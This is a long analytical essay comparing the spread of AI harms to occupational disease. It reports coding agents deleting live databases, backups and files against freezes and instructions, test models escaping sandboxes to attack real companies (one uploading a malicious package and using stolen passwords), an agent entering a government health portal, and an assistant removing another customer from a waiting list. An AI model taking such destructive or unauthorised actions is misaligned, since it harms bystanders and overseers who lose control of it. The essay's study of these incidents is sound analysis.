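Smoking causes 85 to 90% of lung cancers, according to Bang, but doctors had not firmly established the link before 1950. Smokers had no shared employer or plant physician, and there were so many of them that a smoker with lung cancer did not look unusual. The usual route to discovery therefore missed the most important known cause of cancer. An AI system that made all its users slightly worse at judging evidence would be much more like smoking than like vinyl chloride.

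Even a distinctive disease in a factory can escape notice. Vinyl chloride also dissolves the bones at the ends of the fingers, sometimes within a year or two of starting work. The American industry began in the early 1940s, but doctors did not describe this condition in detail until the 1960s. Falk and Steenland can't tell whether doctors missed it for 20 years or something in the process had changed.

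IARC has evaluated only about 1,000 agents, while more than 80,000 chemicals are registered for use in the United States. Loomis and colleagues note that for most of the agents evaluated, the evidence on cancer in people is inadequate. IARC gives priority to agents already suspected of causing cancer, so the proportion found dangerous doesn't show how many of the rest are.

Where a hazard is first found also depends on where researchers look. Of the 173 deaths in the vinyl chloride register, 106 were in Western Europe, 57 in North America and ten elsewhere, partly because production started earlier in rich countries. But Soffritti and colleagues report that poorer countries continued to use older equipment, which probably exposes workers to more of the gas. Kentucky doctors twice mistook the cancer it causes for cirrhosis, and a hospital that does few autopsies would easily miss it. Other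 dangerous work has moved as well. China's production of coke, a coal fuel whose fumes cause lung cancer, grew more than fivefold between 1970 and 1995 while production in Europe and North America fell. The most heavily exposed workers are now often in countries where few researchers study them.

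## AI failures among heavy users and the first firms to delegate work

AI failures seem to fit only part of the pattern of vinyl chloride, whose harms turned up first among the people with the highest exposure. Many programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents in 2025, when most other people were still asking chatbots questions, and programmers have reported some of the most striking failures. But lawyers have a longer public list of failures than programmers do, and AI agents have also broken into the systems of organisations that weren't using them.

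### Deleted databases and lost files

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to alter the database. Replit then announced that it would automatically separate customers' live databases from their development ones.

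PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar accident on 24 April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a copy of the system used for testing) when it encountered a login that did not match. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent then used an access token with far broader permissions than the job needed. It deleted the live database and the backups with one command to PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. A narrower token would have stopped the command, and a backup with another company would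 have made the deletion much less serious. The rental businesses lost service because of an agent they had not chosen.

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test some repairs on a copy of his files and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes the incident. Ten jobs of this kind had gone well, but in the eleventh, the copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to his working files. While clearing up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 files that he needed. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) puts the deletion time at just over 100 seconds. The agent also destroyed the saved history that he would normally have used to restore the files. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, ten clean jobs rule out only failure rates above about 26%, and only if the eleventh job is like the first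 ten.

Large firms have had accidents too. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to manage their costs. Engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Financial Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. Amazon told Reuters that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", according to The Standard of Hong Kong. In both accounts, the agent could make a drastic change that somebody should have prevented. The Financial Times also reported that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person.

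How often this happens at Amazon is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal documents had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

By the autumn of 2026, people outside software were losing files in the same way. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) explains that Baude recovered them only because Dropbox had kept old versions where Claude could not reach them. A television production apparently fared worse when an unsupervised agent with access to its server reportedly deleted a show's entire edit,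 according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

All of these agents could destroy something valuable without anyone approving the command. That alone doesn't show that missing review was the cause, because accidents only come to light when nothing stopped them. Such access may also be common. If nine in ten firms give their agents this much access, then about nine in ten of the firms that lose data will have given it, even if access makes no difference to the risk. To rule this out, someone would have to compare firms that lost data with similar firms that didn't, as epidemiologists compare patients with healthy people. Without that comparison, the mechanism still provides some evidence that access matters, since an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it.

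Heavy use probably best explains why these accidents happened in software first. Merged code changes involving AI agents grew 28-fold on GitHub in ten months, so even a small, constant accident rate would have produced many more accidents. Heavy use is a worse explanation for which firms are on the list, since a founder trying out a product, a start-up and a lone developer are unlikely to be the world's heaviest users of coding agents. But all three made their own losses public, while the Amazon cases were leaked, and a bank that lost a database this way would probably announce a technical fault.

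The companies that sell coding agents could use their own logs to largely settle whether accidents depend on how much the agents are used or on whether people review their work. They would need to count the destructive commands that users later reversed or complained about, per thousand hours of agent work, and break the count down by customer size and the agent's level of access. If the rate is the same for everyone, accidents happen mostly where agents are used most, but if it falls steeply when a person has to approve deletions, they depend mainly on review.

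### Break-ins during safety tests

AI developers use their models before anyone else does, and use them very intensively. They run some tests with the safeguards turned off. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine on a network that is supposed to be closed and retrieve hidden text. In 2026 several companies discovered that the networks they had used for these exercises were not closed.

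On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional one, so it attacked the real one in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

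In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a made-up company's programmers to install a package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. Nothing in the exercise had mentioned this company, but Mythos 5 used passwords stolen from it to get further into its systems.

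Other developers had similar incidents. Meta announced in August that one of its models had hacked another company, also after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In May, Google's Gemini models had entered three companies' systems, two with login details from public code repositories and one by guessing passwords. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information, apparently because it detected that it had reached the wrong systems.

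These break-ins were rare: Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, someone who ran one such test a day would wait almost 130 years, on average, for an incident. Only a company that runs a very large number of tests would be likely to have one within a few months, as the heavy-use explanation predicts.

Missing checks also contributed. Anthropic says that it and its contractor, Irregular, could have verified that every route to the internet was closed, watched the logs during the tests, or read the transcripts more thoroughly. Irregular also ran the tests in which Gemini got out, so the incidents at Anthropic and Google are not independent, and one contractor's mistakes may account for most of them.

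The models themselves also differed. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the setup, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as simulated. By September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the problem, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Ordinary customers would encounter harm much less often than either figure suggests, because they rarely instruct a model to carry out a cyberattack and the released versions have safeguards that were absent from the tests.

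The first people harmed in these cases were bystanders. Other organisations lost passwords and data, while the AI developers' own systems mostly came through unharmed. The dial painters, by contrast, swallowed the radium themselves. The affected organisations were also badly placed to notice, and neither of the two that Anthropic initially reached had detected anything. Hugging Face did detect its intruder and fought back, at first with Anthropic's models. The models' safety rules blocked much of the work, Fortune (2026) reported, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

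*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026 and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government nearly three months later, on 10 September, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

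The order in which the public learned of these cases depended on when they were found and reported. The earliest known break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in its first search and found it in August. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July and saw no need to disclose them, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September, after a newspaper reported them. Anthropic has since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A developer that has never searched its transcripts will also have nothing to report. To compare developers fairly, outsiders would need to know how many runs each has searched, how it searched them, and how many of those runs had an open connection.

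Agents in ordinary use can harm bystanders too. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, described an AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes for its user. It booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. Most people removed from a waiting list this way would assume the gym had made a mistake, so such cases probably happen much more often than they are reported.

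### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two lawyers at a small New York firm submitted a brief against the airline Avianca that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company Vaquill AI.

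The rate at which new cases entered the database rose and then levelled off, even though AI use continued to spread. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database had 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a total of 1,545 for 4 June. That works out at fewer than two new cases a day in 2025, just over five a day in the first five months of 2026, and five a day from June to October. Lawyers may have started checking their citations, but judges may also have stopped writing about every fake one, or Charlotin may be finding a smaller share of the decisions.

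The United States has 68% of the cases but, by Microsoft's estimates, only about 7% of the world's AI users. Use alone can't explain a difference that large. American lawyers build their arguments on earlier decisions, so an AI system has more opportunities to invent one, and American courts put many of their rulings online in English, where Charlotin and his readers can find them.

Comparing firms within one country removes much of that problem. Charlotin records which party used AI, the tool, and the penalty, but not the size of the firm. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, looked up firm sizes for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025). In 114 American cases involving lawyers, about 90% of the firms were solo or small practices.

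In a 2024 American Bar Association survey, 46% of lawyers at firms with at least 100 lawyers reported that their firm used AI, compared with 18% of solo lawyers. If every user were equally likely to file an invented case, lawyers at large firms would have about 2.6 times as many of these filings per head as solo lawyers. The actual pattern seems to be closer to the reverse, partly because most American law firms are small and lawyers at big firms spend more time on deals and advice that never reach a court. Even so, this is fairly good evidence against heavy use as the main explanation for these filings.

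Missing review is a better explanation for these failures. At a large firm, a junior lawyer usually checks the citations before a partner signs, while a solo lawyer may have nobody to ask. Better software doesn't remove the need for that check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and others, which found that specialised legal research tools invent or misstate material 17 to 33% of the time. Large firms also make these errors when review fails. In 2025, a lawyer at one firm sent an AI-generated outline to colleagues at K&L Gates, which has well over a thousand lawyers, for a case against the insurer State Farm. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and the court-appointed official handling the dispute ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

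The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that most of the rulings in the database up to then came from American cases in which people were representing themselves. These litigants have no colleague to check their work, and someone with a single lawsuit is unlikely to be a heavy user of AI for legal research.

Court filings are also unusually easy to check. The opposing side has a strong reason to look up every citation, and a case either exists or doesn't. An invented case in private advice to a client would be much harder to find, so the true total of legal errors could be many times higher, and large firms could have a bigger share of the errors that stay private. A cheap random audit would tell these explanations apart. Researchers could take a few hundred briefs from firms of each size, look up every citation, and ask the firms how often they use AI and who checks the results.

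### Heavy chatbot users

The most widely cited figures on consumers come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many people show signs of serious distress in their conversations in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even very small percentages represent many people.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
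|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

If ChatGPT's users live where AI users in general live, and signs of suicidal planning are equally common among users everywhere, then about 800,000 of the 1.2 million users who show these signs are in the Global South.

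These counts measure distress among users but don't show that ChatGPT caused it. A US government survey found that about 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would have many suicidal users even if it affected no one's mood. Rare signs are also hard to measure. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms.

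In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, but let them choose how much to use the chatbot. Participants who used it more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these differences, because someone who becomes lonely in the second week may turn to a chatbot in the third, which would produce the same correlation.

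Kirk and colleagues ran larger experiments, with about 3,500 people, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They varied how strongly a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship and randomly assigned participants to versions. Over a month, people came to like the relationship-seeking versions less but grew more attached to them, and their emotional health did not measurably improve. This is better evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, but it doesn't show what many hours of use a day would do, since the participants had short conversations.

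Lawsuits describe far heavier users. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents, who sued OpenAI, say he had been exchanging up to 650 messages a day with ChatGPT and that it discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several cases, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida.

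These cases fit the idea of a threshold dose, but they would almost certainly fit it even if the idea were wrong, because lawyers choose the cases with the most alarming transcripts, and a person with 650 messages a day leaves a much longer transcript than someone with five. Raine's parents learned of the conversations only when they looked through his phone after his death. If a family can't unlock the phone, or lives in a country where suing an American company is impractical, their case would be missing from these figures.

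Missing review may matter here as well, because a chatbot conversation usually includes no other person who could call someone if the user described a suicidal plan. Heavy use is still the leading explanation for emotional dependence, but for suicide and psychosis the evidence is too weak to favor any explanation. Researchers could recruit people who use chatbots for several hours a day and ask a randomly chosen half to cut down. If that half became less lonely than the rest, heavy use would be at least part of the cause. Suicide is far too rare for such an experiment, so researchers would need to link chatbot records to death records, with strong privacy protection.

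### Firms that lose money before they gain

Some losses from AI fall on the firms that adopt it and involve no accident. Economists have found that a firm's productivity often falls after it installs a major new technology and later rises above its old level, forming a J on a graph. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson attribute the initial fall partly to firms first having to invest in things that don't show up in their accounts, such as training and new ways of working.

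Suppose a factory's 100 workers make 1,000 parts a day. The factory moves ten of them off the line to set up an AI system that inspects parts, and output falls to 900. Output per worker drops from 10 to 9, although the ten are building something useful. Once the system works and they go back to the line, the factory makes 1,150 parts a day, or 11.5 per worker. A firm that gave up in the first year would have seen only the drop in output.

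McElheran, Yang, Kroff and Brynjolfsson looked for this pattern in American manufacturing in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 on tens of thousands of firms. Firms that adopted AI lost an average of 1.33 percentage points of productivity in the short run. When the team adjusted for firms being more likely to adopt AI if they expect larger gains, the estimated loss rose to around 60 percentage points. That figure is so large that it probably describes an unusual group of firms, but both estimates show a loss. Adopters also had more half-finished goods in stock, as one would expect if the new systems were disrupting production.

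The losses were concentrated in older firms. Some of these firms dropped structured management practices, such as monitoring production against targets, when they adopted AI, and this accounted for about a third of the older firms' losses. The comparison between firms that kept the practices and firms that dropped them is some of the clearest evidence in any of these domains that missing checks worsen the losses from AI.

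This result probably owes little to some failures being more visible than others, because the Census Bureau asks a broad sample of manufacturers the same questions whether or not anything has gone wrong. However, the data were collected before ChatGPT existed and mostly concern industrial systems such as machine vision. The result may not carry over to chatbots, since a firm can cancel a subscription much more easily than it can undo a new production line.

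Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later, but the comparison could include only firms that survived until 2021. If some early adopters closed because of what they spent on AI, the later gains look better than they were. To check, researchers would need to follow every adopter, including those that closed, from the year before it adopted AI and record how much of its work it delegated.

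## AI misuse against people who may not use AI

People who may never have used AI can be harmed when others misuse it, whereas a firm whose own AI agent deletes its database at least chose to use the agent. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) reports that intruders exposed 10.78 million customer records from Yakiniku King, a Japanese chain of grilled-meat restaurants, in 2026. The breach was one of a wave of attacks that security experts link to criminals with AI tools, and it affected customers whether or not they used AI themselves.

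A national adoption rate mostly counts people who are neither offenders nor especially likely victims. Harm from misuse depends on where offenders can get tools, whom they can reach, what they gain and how good the target's defences are. A country where few people use AI can therefore suffer harm early if offenders can reach its people's photographs, phones or bank accounts.

### What an attempt costs

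An offender who wants money has a reason to try a target if the expected profit is above zero:

expected profit = chance of success × gain − cost of the attempt

Suppose a criminal is choosing which of three countries to target. Each attempt costs $60 in labor, plus another $120 where it requires a speaker of an uncommon language. AI then cuts the cost to $5 per attempt in all three.

| Target | Chance of success | Gain | Expected profit before AI | Expected profit with AI |
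|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country, common language | 1% | $10,000 | $40 | $95 |
| Rich country, uncommon language, older computer systems | 1.5% | $10,000 | −$30 | $145 |
| Poor country, common language, weak defences | 3% | $1,000 | −$30 | $25 |

Before AI, only the first country is worth attacking. Once attackers use AI, all three are, and the second becomes the most profitable target because its language no longer protects its older systems. The third is still the least profitable. This doesn't depend on how many people in those countries use AI, unless they use it to defend themselves.

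Real offenders also consider the risk of arrest, and many of them don't want money at all.

### Fake sexual images

South Korea had one of the first waves of sexual deepfakes to draw national attention. In August 2024, Korean journalists revealed Telegram channels where users swapped fake sexual pictures of women and girls they knew, often classmates or teachers. One channel had about 220,000 members. Smaller cases had surfaced earlier, including one in September 2023 in Almendralejo, Spain, where boys had made fake nude pictures of more than 20 girls.

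South Korean police recorded 156 such crimes in 2021, 297 in the first seven months of 2024 and about 1,200 in all of 2024. The monthly average in 2024 rose from about 42 before the story broke to about 180 afterwards. Much of the jump probably came from victims checking the channels and going to the police, since offenders are unlikely to have become four times as active at that moment.

Of the 682 suspects that South Korean police caught that year, 548 were teenagers. Many victims knew the offender from school, so the harm depended on whether someone near the victim had access to AI. A national adoption rate is a poor measure of that access, because a boy can make a picture in a few minutes with a free tool. South Korea was not yet a leading adopter at the time, and its rapid growth in AI use came later.

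The newest evidence on children comes from poorer countries. In February 2026 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published an estimate from surveys in 11 countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Morocco and Pakistan. It worked with Interpol and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. At least 1.2 million children in those countries reported that somebody had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this had happened to one child in 25.

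None of the 11 countries is near the top of Microsoft's ranking of AI use, so the harm can become common without high national adoption. But because the study included no leading adopters, such as Singapore or Ireland, it can't show whether children there are safer or worse off. In the United States, the child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in 2024, and about one in 17 said it had happened to them. That rate is higher than one in 25, but it covers the respondents' whole lives and an older group.

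In 2023 Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said that somebody had made or shared a fake sexual image of them. The highest rates were in Australia, South Korea and Mexico. This ranking doesn't match the ranking by AI use well, since Microsoft estimates that Mexico has the lowest rate of use of the ten and Australia one of the highest. Even if adoption did matter, the survey might not show it, because with about 1,600 people per country, a rate of 3% has a margin of error of nearly a percentage point. People also can't report images they don't know about.

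Evidence on women across many countries is weaker still. In a 2025 survey for UN Women, nearly a quarter of the women activists, human rights defenders and journalists who responded had experienced online abuse involving AI. Women in public life face more abuse than most women, and those who had experienced it may have been more likely to respond, so the result doesn't show the rate among women in general.

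### Cloned voices and false colleagues

In fraud, the offender can be much farther from the victim. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

Later that year, Hong Kong police arrested 27 people over a romance scam that had taken about $46 million. The group had used deepfakes to appear as attractive women on video calls with men in places including Taiwan, Singapore and India. The same offenders could call men in Singapore, which has one of the highest rates of AI use in the world, and in India, which has one of the lower ones.

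Some of the largest scam operations work from countries where few people use AI. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. Cambodia is near the bottom of Microsoft's ranking of countries by AI use. A scam compound using chatbots and face-swapping software could reach victims on every continent, but it would hardly change the country's overall rate of AI use.

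The best official figures on the money lost are American. The FBI's annual report on internet crime first counted complaints involving AI separately in its 2025 edition, which recorded more than 22,000 of them, with losses of about $893 million. That was roughly 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses, so the average loss was about twice as large as for complaints in general. The count includes only cases where the victim reported the crime and thought AI was involved. It therefore misses victims who didn't realize AI was used, such as a grandmother who still believes she heard her grandson, and it might include people who were fooled by an ordinary impersonator but blame AI because it is less embarrassing.

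Older people lose the most money to online crime, although younger people are not much safer. In 2024 Americans aged 60 and over reported $4.9 billion of the $16.6 billion in losses that the FBI recorded. But in the Federal Trade Commission's data for the same year, 44% of people in their twenties who reported a fraud had lost money, compared with 24% of those in their seventies, though older victims typically lost more. These figures cover fraud of every kind. AI could change the pattern, because cloned voices work best on people who will pay at once to help a relative in trouble, while fake video calls from a boss only work on employees.

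Countries define and record fraud too differently for a reliable ranking of victims by country. The FBI's count consists mostly of Americans because it is mostly Americans who file complaints with the FBI.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks offer better evidence on timing, because several governments reported a rise within a few weeks of each other. Human offenders were behind these attacks, unlike the break-ins by models under test.

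On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were now taking automated tools that security professionals had built for authorised tests and combining them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools exploited only familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities, but they worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failed attempts and cost little to run.

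The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Differences between organisations' defences may therefore matter more now. A password left in a public place might once have gone unnoticed for years because no human attacker had the patience to look for it.

The FBI published a similar warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), on 5 December. It described campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors and in government and law enforcement. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells the agency to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026: *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI did not name the attackers or the American agencies they had targeted. Earlier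 that week, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had reported responding to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

The order of these announcements doesn't reliably show who was attacked first. On 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive warned of a coming surge, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise with the number of known weaknesses, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later the agency dated the rise to September. The UK, which has one of the world's better-equipped security agencies, therefore recognised the increase in attacks about two months after it began.

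The current tools are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect. Well-monitored organisations should therefore record a larger share of attacks, but the noise will help little where nobody reads the logs. The NCSC expects that quieter tools may follow.

### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan has the clearest published figures. Companies there must report a personal data breach within three to five days of discovering it, and the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has released a monthly count of unauthorised access reports.

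| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of breaches affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in October was more than nine times the rate in April. The 2,094 reports since April exceeded the 1,256 for the whole previous financial year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an analysis by the website Nippon.com. The breaches exposed about 260 million people's records. That total is twice Japan's population because many people were on more than one stolen list.

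The regulator did not count how many of these attacks involved AI. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considers it highly likely that attackers used AI to study and enter their targets. The office based this judgement on the speed and thoroughness of the attacks, so it can't be used to estimate the share that involved AI.

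Double counting may explain some of the jump. When a company pays a contractor to handle its data and someone hacks the contractor, both may report the same incident. An attack on one contractor with 300 clients could produce 301 reports. Sim and Teo describe an intrusion at a supplier called Arcadia that affected nearly 800 organisations, including at least 111 municipalities. The regulator's table leaves out public bodies, but if 300 of the other clients had reported by 16 October, this one intrusion would account for more than a third of the month's reports.

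Attacks on such providers did increase, though, even when each is counted once. MM Research Institute found fewer than ten breaches a month at providers of online business services until the summer, and 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that a single attack on 13 November led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, more than the number of reports the regulator received between April and mid-October.

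Publicity probably contributed to the rise in reports too. A minister warned the public about the leaks on 6 October, and three days later the government told businesses to check their web systems. Some must have looked at their records for the first time in months and found an old intrusion. But before those warnings, reports had nearly doubled between April and September. Reports of the largest breaches also rose sharply, from 19 in six months to 22 in 16 days. Better detection is a weaker explanation for that increase, because companies are less likely to overlook a theft of a million records than a small one.

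Taken together, the figures are good evidence of a real surge, but the number of separate attacks probably grew by much less than ninefold.

### Whether AI broke the language barrier

For years, a foreign criminal who wanted to trick a Japanese company had to write convincing Japanese. A reader could tell from the first line that a clumsy email from the "tax office" was fake. An intruder who got past this stage still had to work out which files were valuable and, after locking them, negotiate a ransom. Criminal groups could hire translators, but attacking English speakers was easier.

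According to several accounts of the 2026 attacks, AI has removed this protection. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* makes the claim in its title, and Taniguchi (2026), in *日本へのサイバー攻撃が急増､AIが｢黒幕｣なのか？*, attributes the surge to the collapse of the "Japanese-language wall". But experts interviewed for *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) thought AI agents and free hacking tools help criminals exploit Japan's outdated computer systems as well as overcome the language barrier.

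The language explanation is plausible for fraud and deceptive emails, but it fits the October figures less well. According to ScanNetSecurity, the National Cybersecurity Office describes attackers who search exhaustively through Japanese systems that are open to the internet, enter through any weakness they find, and quickly copy personal data. Very little of that requires good Japanese, because a web server flaw is the same in any country and a column of email addresses looks much the same in any language.

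The timing also suggests that language was not the main obstacle. Chatbots could already write fluent Japanese in 2024, about two years before the surge began. The surge came in the same autumn as the rise in Britain and the warnings in the United States, two countries where attackers faced no comparable language barrier. Cheap tools that can carry out most of an attack by themselves are a better explanation for a rise in all three countries at once. Language may still have contributed to the rise in Japan, because these tools can also read any Japanese text they encounter.

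Weak defences have more direct evidence behind them. On 6 November ITmedia reported a government notice that had found several breaches apparently caused by inadequate basic security. It also pointed to attackers' use of AI. The two explanations fit together, since a tool that tries every door does the most damage where many doors are unlocked. (A set of flaws in PHP, a common programming language for websites, alarmed Japanese companies in late October, but it became public too late to explain the regulator's figures.)

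Comparing attacks that depend on language with attacks that don't could separate these explanations. If AI helped attackers mainly by translating, deceptive messages in Japanese should have increased much more than break-ins through web servers, and Japan and South Korea should have seen larger increases than English-speaking countries with similarly old systems. If AI helped mainly by making attackers faster, break-ins should have increased by about the same amount everywhere. Existing counts can't show which explanation is right because their definitions differ by country.

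Speakers of uncommon languages may also lose their protection from AI-written fraud at different times. AI models work best in languages with a lot of text online, which include Japanese and Korean. Adoption is about 20% lower in countries where languages with little online text dominate, according to Help Net Security's *The next tech divide is written in AI diffusion*. A model that writes a language too poorly for ordinary use will often write it too poorly for fraud. Speakers of those languages may therefore keep some protection for a few more years, although models' own safeguards can be weaker in the same languages. Their language does not protect them from attackers who scan their servers.

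### Whether rich countries still come first

Some experts attribute the surge more simply to Japan and South Korea being rich and doing almost everything online. Kim Seung-joo, a professor at Korea University's School of Cybersecurity, told Sim and Teo that both are prime targets because of their "hyper-digitised economies" and many wealthy companies. Anderson and colleagues point out that Japan has the world's second-largest pool of savings and that its manufacturers are important links in the global technology supply chain. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If so, criminals who sought money before AI should still target rich economies.

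For cyberattacks and large frauds, this view is probably right about wealth and connection, but it is less convincing about adoption, which usually accompanies both. Japan helps separate adoption from wealth, because in mid-2025 a smaller share of people used AI there than in Jordan, a much poorer country. Criminals who chose targets by their AI use, rather than by how much money they could take, would have preferred Jordan to Japan. One country can't prove the point, and a wave of breaches in Jordan might have received much less attention.

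Lower costs also make being poor less of a protection. With $6,000 to spend, a criminal in the example above could afford 100 attempts at $60 each, and would aim them all at the richest country. At $5 each, the same money buys 1,200 attempts, and once the best targets run out or improve their defences, the rest go to people who weren't worth the trouble before. Rich countries would still have the first cases, but the first cases in poorer countries would follow sooner.

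Sexual deepfakes are the main exception. The offender often wants to humiliate someone or gain status among friends, and can do so by targeting a classmate, whether in Morocco or Norway. Such an offender has no reason to seek out wealthier victims, so once the tools are free, there is little reason to expect these deepfakes to appear first in rich countries.

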